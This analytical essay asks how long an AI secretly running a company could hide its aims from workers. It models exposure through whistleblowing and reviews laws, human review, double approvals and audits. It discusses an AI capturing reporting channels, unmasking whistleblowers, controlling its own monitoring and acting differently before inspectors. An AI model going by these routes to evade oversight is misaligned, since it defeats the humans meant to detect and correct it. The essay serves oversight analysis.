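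People also keep quiet because they fear getting a bad name and damaging relationships they value. In a study summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, 85% of employees had at some time felt unable to raise an important issue with a supervisor, and this fear was the reason they gave most often. A worker who told her colleagues that a hostile AI was running the company would risk more embarrassment than one who made an ordinary complaint.

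A problem that everyone can see may go unreported. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue in *The voice bystander effect* that employees are less willing to raise a concern when they think others know about it too. The business school Maryland Smith (2019) describes their three studies, of employees at a large electronics company, students, and working adults. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good.

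Despite this reluctance, a report can still be more likely when more people know. Suppose only one worker knew that a warehouse had no customers, and had a 30% chance of reporting it. If ten workers knew, the chance of at least one report would be higher than 30% unless each worker's chance fell below about 3.5%.

In *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions*, Spector describes a study in which he and his colleagues asked 110 workers about a time when a supervisor had wanted them to do something unethical. About a third had complied, a third had refused and a third had complied only in part. One teacher, told to pass a student so that he could play sports, offered to let him make up the missing work instead. Workers who knew that higher management would support a refusal felt able to say no. The workers were describing their own behavior, so some accounts may be flattering.

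Financial rewards also seem to make employees more likely to report wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where American law often entitles a whistleblower to a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

### When the report goes to the captor

Workers are more willing to report when senior managers support them, but in a captured institution those managers may be the wrong people to tell. When whistleblowers in ACFE's cases did not use a formal channel, they went first to their direct supervisor more often than to anyone else. That makes sense if the supervisor is honest and can take the matter to someone who will investigate, but if the chain of command ends with an AI, the AI learns from the report who is suspicious.

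Formal hotlines seem to work well in ordinary companies. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without, though organisations with hotlines may also be better run in other ways. But a hotline's independence depends on who reads the messages. If a company had handled complaints well in the past, workers would be more likely to report internally, and if an AI later took control of the company, that trust would keep their reports from reaching outsiders.

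Even an honest compliance officer might send the technician's work orders to the planning department, get back a convincing explanation prepared by an AI, and close the case.

The technician would find it hard to tell this from ordinary indifference. Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist in the FBI's crime laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors in the 1990s about unsound forensic work. They ignored him for years, even though no one had secretly taken control of the FBI. A worker whose complaint is ignored therefore learns little about who is in charge, because many organisations still controlled by their rightful owners also ignore complaints.

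### When outsiders don't believe it

A worker who gives up on reporting a suspicion inside her company can go to a regulator, the police or a newspaper. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) collects cases in which people made truthful reports to outsiders like these and changed very little.

In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the National Security Agency (NSA) access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to warn people about the agency's surveillance. The press reported some of this and Congress took an interest, but the programme continued. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, got a different response in 2013 because he had copies of the agency's documents.

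Peter Buxtun had a similar experience with the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The doctors published their results in medical journals throughout the study. Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, tried repeatedly to expose the study before he succeeded in 1972. A group of professionals, including another employee of the service, sent an editorial about it to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but nothing came of it.

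Hagen also lists people who supposedly confessed to a part in the assassination of President Kennedy, but those confessions may well be false. Most strange accusations are wrong, and an editor who receives one can't easily tell whether it is more like Klein's or more like those confessions.

False alarms would make a true report harder to believe. Suppose 30 workers at a captured company write to a regulator every year, and so do 30 workers at each of 1,000 honest companies. The regulator then receives 30,000 mistaken letters and 30 accurate ones each year. An official who read them all carefully would still have good reason to doubt any one of them.

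The technician might do better not to mention AI in the letter. Three warehouses of transformers that nobody ordered suggest a possible fraud, which investigators know how to pursue. They could find the AI while looking for a thief, or they could blame a careless purchasing clerk and end the investigation.

### Grimes's model of how secrets leak

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a large group of people could keep a secret. He wanted to test popular theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In its simplest form, his model is

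*L* = 1 – exp(–*Npt*)

where *L* is the chance that the secret has come out, *N* the number of people who know it, *p* the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year, and *t* the number of years. The product *Npt* is the number of leaks to expect in that time. The formula turns it into the chance of at least one leak, on the assumption that leaks happen independently and that one is enough.

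Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the NSA's surveillance, the Tuskegee study and the FBI's forensic failures. The NSA had about 30,000 staff, and its programme lasted about six years before Snowden exposed it. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then, which makes *p* at least about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study gave almost the same value, and the FBI case gave one about 60 times higher. He used the lowest value, to be generous to the conspirators.

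If 10,000 people know a secret and each has a 4 in a million chance of leaking it in a given year, the expected number of leaks is 0.04 a year. Over five years that makes 0.2 leaks, and the chance of exposure is about 18%. If 100,000 people knew, it would be about 86%.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases were far too few and that Grimes had guessed how many people knew each secret. Most NSA staff had presumably never heard of the programme. If only 300 had, *p* would be about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than Grimes's estimate. Robbins also found an error in Grimes's formula for conspiracies that lose members over time. Grimes fixed the formula in *Correction* (2016), and his results for groups of constant size did not change.

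Hagen points out that Grimes could use only secrets that had been exposed, which would make *p* too high if many others never are. The bias Robbins found in the NSA figure would make *p* too low, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Hagen also thinks the Tuskegee study alone refutes the model, but it doesn't. Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became the standard treatment, and Hagen is right that the doctors deceived their patients for 40. But with Grimes's figure of 6,700 people, the formula gives such a secret about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years.

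The model fails for a different reason when workers don't know the secret. Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of a deception towards *N*. In the purest version of the captured-institution argument, no human knows the AI's aims, so *N* is zero and the model gives a zero chance of exposure, however many people the AI employs. That can't be right, because ordinary people do uncover secrets that nobody has told them.

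According to the philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, people who were not conspirators exposed the secret in all three of Grimes's own cases. Whitehurst, Buxtun and Snowden worked in or for the institutions concerned, discovered what was going on and objected. To estimate how long an AI could deceive its workers, we need to model people like them.

### A calculation for workers who don't know the secret

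For an accidental discovery to become a public exposure, a worker has to notice real evidence of a hidden aim, report it, and convince somebody who is able to act. The expected number of exposures in a year is the number of workers multiplied by the chance of each step.

Suppose an AI directs 100,000 workers, and that each year one in 1,000 of them notices a real sign, 30% of those report it, and 1% of the reports convince someone able to act. Then each year 100 workers notice, 30 report, and there are 0.3 exposures on average. Over five years, the expected number of exposures is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 78%.

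All these values are invented for illustration. The 30% is roughly half the reporting rate in the surveys, because a vague suspicion is harder to report than bullying. The 1% is so low because the claim would sound strange. One of the four people who spoke out about the NSA succeeded, but their claims were easier to believe because spying is the agency's job.

The next table shows what happens when one value changes and the others stay the same.

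| Change | Exposures a year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 78% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 workers | 0.03 | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 notices a sign | 0.03 | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 10% report it | 0.1 | 39% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 60% report it | 0.6 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 reports convinces | 0.03 | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 1 in 10 reports convinces | 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

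Reducing any one of the values to a tenth has the same effect, but we are much less sure of some values than of others. The share of people who report is unlikely to be far above the 50 to 64% in the surveys, so better protection for whistleblowers could perhaps double the rate of exposure. The chances of noticing a sign and of convincing somebody could each easily be ten times higher or lower than the values here. The chance of exposure within five years would be 1.5% if both were ten times lower, and exposure would be nearly certain within months if both were ten times higher.

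The dispute between optimists and pessimists depends most on the chance that a worker notices something wrong. In Shulman's scenario that chance would be zero, because an honest firm would give the same orders, so it would not matter how willing workers were to report or how closely regulators watched.

The formula also assumes that the chance of exposure is the same every year, which is roughly true of ordinary frauds. If half of the frauds still hidden were discovered every 12 months, 29% would be discovered within six months and 3% would last longer than five years, while ACFE's figures are 33% and 5%. The slightly higher share of long frauds suggests that some are harder to discover than others.

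Several reports may also be more convincing than one. An editor who ignored one letter about unexplained warehouses might send a reporter after receiving five from different cities. The calculation leaves this out, so it underestimates the chance of exposure when many reports reach the same honest reader.

### What a captured channel does to every report

Thirty reports a year would be hard to suppress only if they could fail separately, since just one has to succeed. If all 30 go to an office that the AI controls, they all fail for the same reason, and sending more reports there would not help.

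Suppose that every worker reports internally, and that there is a 50% chance that the AI controls the people who handle the reports. If it does, the chance of exposure is zero. If it doesn't, each report has a 1% chance of convincing somebody, and the chance of exposure within five years is 78%. The overall chance within five years is therefore 39%, and it never rises above 50%, however many workers there are and however long they serve. Simply halving the chance that a report convinces somebody, from 1% to 0.5%, would give figures that are too high: 53% within five years and 78% within ten.

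| Where reports go | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to an honest channel | 78% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| All to a channel with a 50% chance of capture | 39% | 48% | 50% |
| All to a captured channel | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% to a captured channel, 10% outside | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 80% to a captured channel, 20% outside | 26% | 45% | 95% |

The last two rows show how much a few outside reports raise the chance of exposure. If 10% of reports go to somebody the AI doesn't control, the secret is more likely than not to last ten years but probably won't last 50. Raising that share to 20% nearly doubles the chance of exposure within five years. Persuading twice as many workers to use the captured channel would not make exposure any more likely.

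People outside the company can also report suspicions. A supplier who wonders why a captured company keeps buying transformers has no reason to use that company's hotline. Tips from outsiders led to the discovery of about 15% of ACFE's cases. People other than employees exposed most of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, though some of these people, such as auditors and analysts, depend heavily on information from the company's management.

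The calculation doesn't cover these other routes, which would make exposure more likely. If outsiders had a 5% chance each year of discovering the AI, the chance of exposure would be about 40% within ten years and 92% within 50, even if every worker stayed silent.

### Ten years or fifty

In their conversation, Cotra put self-sufficient AI roughly ten years away and Lee put it roughly 50 years away. With the starting values, a secret kept from 100,000 workers would have about a 5% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting 50. Cotra guessed that an AI would need tens of millions of workers. At ten million, the same values give 30 exposures a year, or one every 12 days.

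Suppose that 30% of workers who notice a real sign report it, and that 1% of reports succeed. For the AI to have an even chance of staying hidden for ten years, no more than about 23 workers a year could notice a real sign. For 50 years, the limit would be about five a year. These limits don't depend on the size of the workforce. Staying under 23 would be hard with 100,000 workers, and with ten million, the orders would have to look ordinary to practically everyone. If the AI controlled the internal channels and only 10% of reports went outside, the limits would rise to about 230 a year for ten years, or 46 a year for 50.

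Fraud records also suggest that ten years is a long time to keep a secret. The ACFE found that frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection. If such frauds are discovered at a constant rate, only about 3% would last a decade, though Madoff's lasted at least 15 years. But the ACFE's median covers only frauds that were eventually discovered, and Dyck and colleagues estimate that most corporate frauds go undetected in normal times.

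An AI that gradually replaced its workers with robots would have fewer people to deceive each year. If its workforce shrank steadily from 100,000 to zero over ten years, the chance of exposure would be 78% instead of 95%.

The signs may also appear only late, when a strike would hardly slow the AI down. If, over ten years, workers had nothing to notice for the first eight and one in 1,000 noticed a sign in each of the last two, the chance of exposure within the ten years would be 45% with the full workforce of 100,000.

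## What rules would help workers check who is giving the orders?

Laws can affect how long a captured institution lasts, for example by requiring a human to approve certain orders or by letting complaints reach an outsider, but no law can show a technician an AI's aims. Legislators wrote most of the rules below for other problems, such as unfair dismissal, embezzlement and war crimes, and the evidence on how well they work comes from those problems.

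### Disclosure and human review

The pessimist's first premise is that the AI controls the source of the orders. Disclosure rules make that control harder to hide, but they don't remove it.

The most detailed law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies such as Uber that organise people's work through an app or website. By a worker's first day, the company must tell her in writing which automated systems monitor her or help make decisions about her, and which factors count most in those decisions. Workers' representatives get a fuller account before the company starts using a system, and national authorities can demand one at any time.

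Under the directive, only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing their job. That protection would matter in a captured institution, because a reviewer whose job depended on the AI would have a reason to agree with it.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, and that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The directive does not cover ordinary employers. The EU's AI Act will require them to tell workers before using AI to assign tasks or evaluate people. However, *Is the algorithm your boss?* (MindLounge, 2026)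 reports that amendments published in July postponed the Act's duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, partly because he thought its notice requirements would burden businesses that used harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a successor, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system. No other American state had such a ban when the legislature passed SB 947, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

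| | EU Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who work through digital platforms | Employees of public and private employers of any size, apart from some under union contracts |
| When the worker learns about the system | By her first working day | When the employer disciplines or dismisses her, if it relied mainly on the system |
| What a human must do | Make any decision to suspend or dismiss | Corroborate the system's output if the employer relies mainly on it |
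| Whom she can ask | A contact person with training and authority | A human contact given in the notice |
| Where it stands | Four of 27 countries met the deadline | In force from 1 July 2027 |

The California law regulates how employers treat workers, so it would apply to a dismissal like the one at Andon Market. It would not apply to an order to replace a cooling pump, and the pessimist's argument is about orders of that kind. The directive goes a little further, since a courier can ask why the software gave her a particular job. But she might learn only that she was the nearest courier, and not what the delivery was for.

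Disclosure could become a formality because so many companies would have something to disclose. MindLounge cites a survey of managers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that 90% of American firms used at least one tool that automated part of a manager's job. The average across four European countries was 79%. Many of these tools are ordinary scheduling software. If almost every employer sends the same notice, few workers will read it carefully. The notices would be more useful to a regulator, which could use them to identify companies that have given an AI real authority and inspect those first.

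There is better evidence for human review, at least as a way to correct mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, where Simet and Bacciarelli both work. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had shut them out of their account at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. But losing her income gives a worker a strong reason to ask for a review, which she wouldn't have if she received an order that looked normal.

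Penalties also vary widely. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. Under SB 947, a violation can carry a $500 penalty, and workers can't sue.

### Will the human just sign?

A company can put a human in charge of a decision that software actually makes. The blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in 13 months. A lawyer for Amazon had written that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, but that doesn't show how often they did.

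SB 947 partly deals with this problem by barring employers from acting on a system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it. SB 7 had no such rule, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. But CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the reviewer may use either other evidence or the data behind the output. A reviewer who used that data would be checking the AI's conclusion against the AI's own records.

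Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests instead of looking for other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it 65% of the time.

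Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

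Other studies are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. A law could apply this finding by holding reviewers accountable for the harmful orders they approve, but employers may be more likely to judge reviewers by how many orders they process.

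Reviewers also need time. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A manager who approves 240 work orders in an eight-hour day has at most two minutes for each. The Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources" for oversight but doesn't specify how many people that means.

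In the flight experiment, a careful student could catch the aid's mistakes because the other instruments were accurate. In Shulman's scenario, the AI controls the reports that a manager would use to check its proposals. Time and diligence wouldn't help a manager who got all their information from the AI, so review is a protection only if the reviewer also has information from another source.

### A person who answers for the order

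Company law already requires human directors. Every British company must have at least one, and in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, every director must be human. Even if an AI manages such a company, there is always a human director whom a court can question and who has the power to remove the AI from management.

But these rules let a board delegate nearly all daily decisions, and they don't ensure that the directors know what their company is doing. In the 1990s, a few residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, were each directors of more than a thousand companies. They were real people, but they can't have known much about most of those businesses.

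A manager's name on a work order helps a worker only if she can reach the manager, and if the manager understands the order and could have refused it. Otherwise the manager is mainly someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a captured company's orders caused an accident, a court might punish the manager who signed them and leave the AI in place.

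### Two approvals and a second channel

Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment or a dangerous operation. This rule also makes it harder for an AI to control the source of orders, because misleading one manager is no longer enough. Confirming orders through a separate channel has a similar effect. Arup would have saved $25 million if its employee had contacted head office before making the transfers.

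The benefit of requiring a second approver depends on whether that person checks the orders. Suppose one approver would stop 60% of harmful orders. Two who judged independently would stop 84%. If the second trusted the first one's signature and checked only one order in ten, the two would stop only about 62%.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check many of the doses. Of 3,563 such doses, 1% got an independent check. In 92.5% of cases, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. The error rate was not significantly lower for double-checked doses than for the few that nobody double-checked. Skitka and her colleagues likewise found that two-person crews followed a faulty automated aid as often as people working alone.

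A rule works better when it gives the worker something that management can't easily take back. Under American safety rules, a technician who services dangerous machinery puts her own lock on its power supply, and normally only she may remove it. The government estimates that compliance with these rules prevents 120 deaths a year. A false message that the work is finished won't open her lock, no matter who runs the company. But the lock protects only people near the machine, and she would remove it once the machine was working, even if the machine was meant for something harmful.

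Confirming an order also establishes less than a worker might think. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The two officers who had to verify every order checked only that it was authentic. The air force told Hering that he had no need to know more, and later discharged him. A technician in a captured company could confirm through three separate channels that an order was genuine and still know nothing about its aim.

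### The duty to refuse

Soldiers must disobey some orders, even genuine ones. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can't plead that he was following orders if the order was manifestly unlawful, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. This duty weakens the premise that workers will follow the orders they receive.

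An Israeli court gave the best-known account of "manifestly unlawful" after border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The victims were coming home from work and did not know that the army had moved the curfew to an earlier hour. The court held that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a black flag. Most officers in nearby villages had received the same orders but let latecomers go home, so some people can recognize a manifestly unlawful order without a judge's help. But in Reserve Police Battalion 101, most of the men took part in the shooting even though their commander had excused anyone who asked.

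An order to repair a transformer is lawful on its face, and a soldier or official who refused it because of a vague suspicion would usually be breaking the law. The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders would therefore become relevant only late in the pessimist's story, when the AI's orders began to harm people visibly.

German law has a procedure for doubtful cases. A federal official who thinks an order is unlawful must tell her immediate superior and, if he insists on the order, the next superior up. If that superior confirms it, she must carry it out and is no longer responsible for it, unless it violates human dignity or she can see that carrying it out would be an offence. This works well against one dishonest boss. In a captured ministry, however, she would be reporting her doubts up the chain of command towards whoever had captured it, and a confirmation would free her from responsibility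 for the order. She can at least demand the confirmation in writing, which leaves evidence for an investigator.

### Reporting to someone outside

External reporting channels weaken the fourth premise, that nobody who notices something wrong gets a hearing. Even a small rise in the share of reports that go outside a captured company makes exposure much more likely. Legal protection could encourage workers to speak up when they would otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

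California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This exception does not address cases where the wrongdoer is an AI.

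SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They are the people most likely to find evidence of an AI's aims, but there are few of them. The law doesn't protect a technician at a power company, or a cleaner at the AI company who notices something odd. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, was broader. As introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, it covered contractors as well as employees and protected reports to regulators and Congress.

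The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers comes closest to a rule for captured institutions. It covers contractors, suppliers and former staff, and lets them report to a public authority without telling the company first. They may go to the press if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. But the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields, and three puzzling work orders may not amount to a breach.

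Such laws can't guarantee that a whistleblower stays anonymous. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. British regulators fined him £642,430 two years later, and he kept his job. Staff at Barclays reported what he had done, but an AI that ran the company's security department might be able to identify a whistleblower without asking anyone for help.

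### Outside auditors

Auditors can examine the AI as well as its orders, so audits could help even if every order looks like one an honest firm would give. Regular audits could also make it harder for the AI to hide its aims for long enough, since it would have to pass every audit until it no longer needed people.

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An AI that took over its own monitoring,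 as in Shulman's scenario, would be accessing systems in this way.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and that the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitments cover AI developers, not the construction firms and utilities where an AI might be giving the orders.

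Auditors expose only a small share of the corporate frauds that are discovered, and Arthur Andersen failed to expose Enron's. One likely reason is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as the six AI companies apparently will.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested changes to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

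The same changes would be possible for AI companies. A public body could choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund, and a second team could repeat some of the tests. An AI's aims are harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, though, because an AI, unlike a factory, may behave differently when it recognises an inspector. The second team would also need its own equipment, or one compromised monitoring system could mislead both teams.
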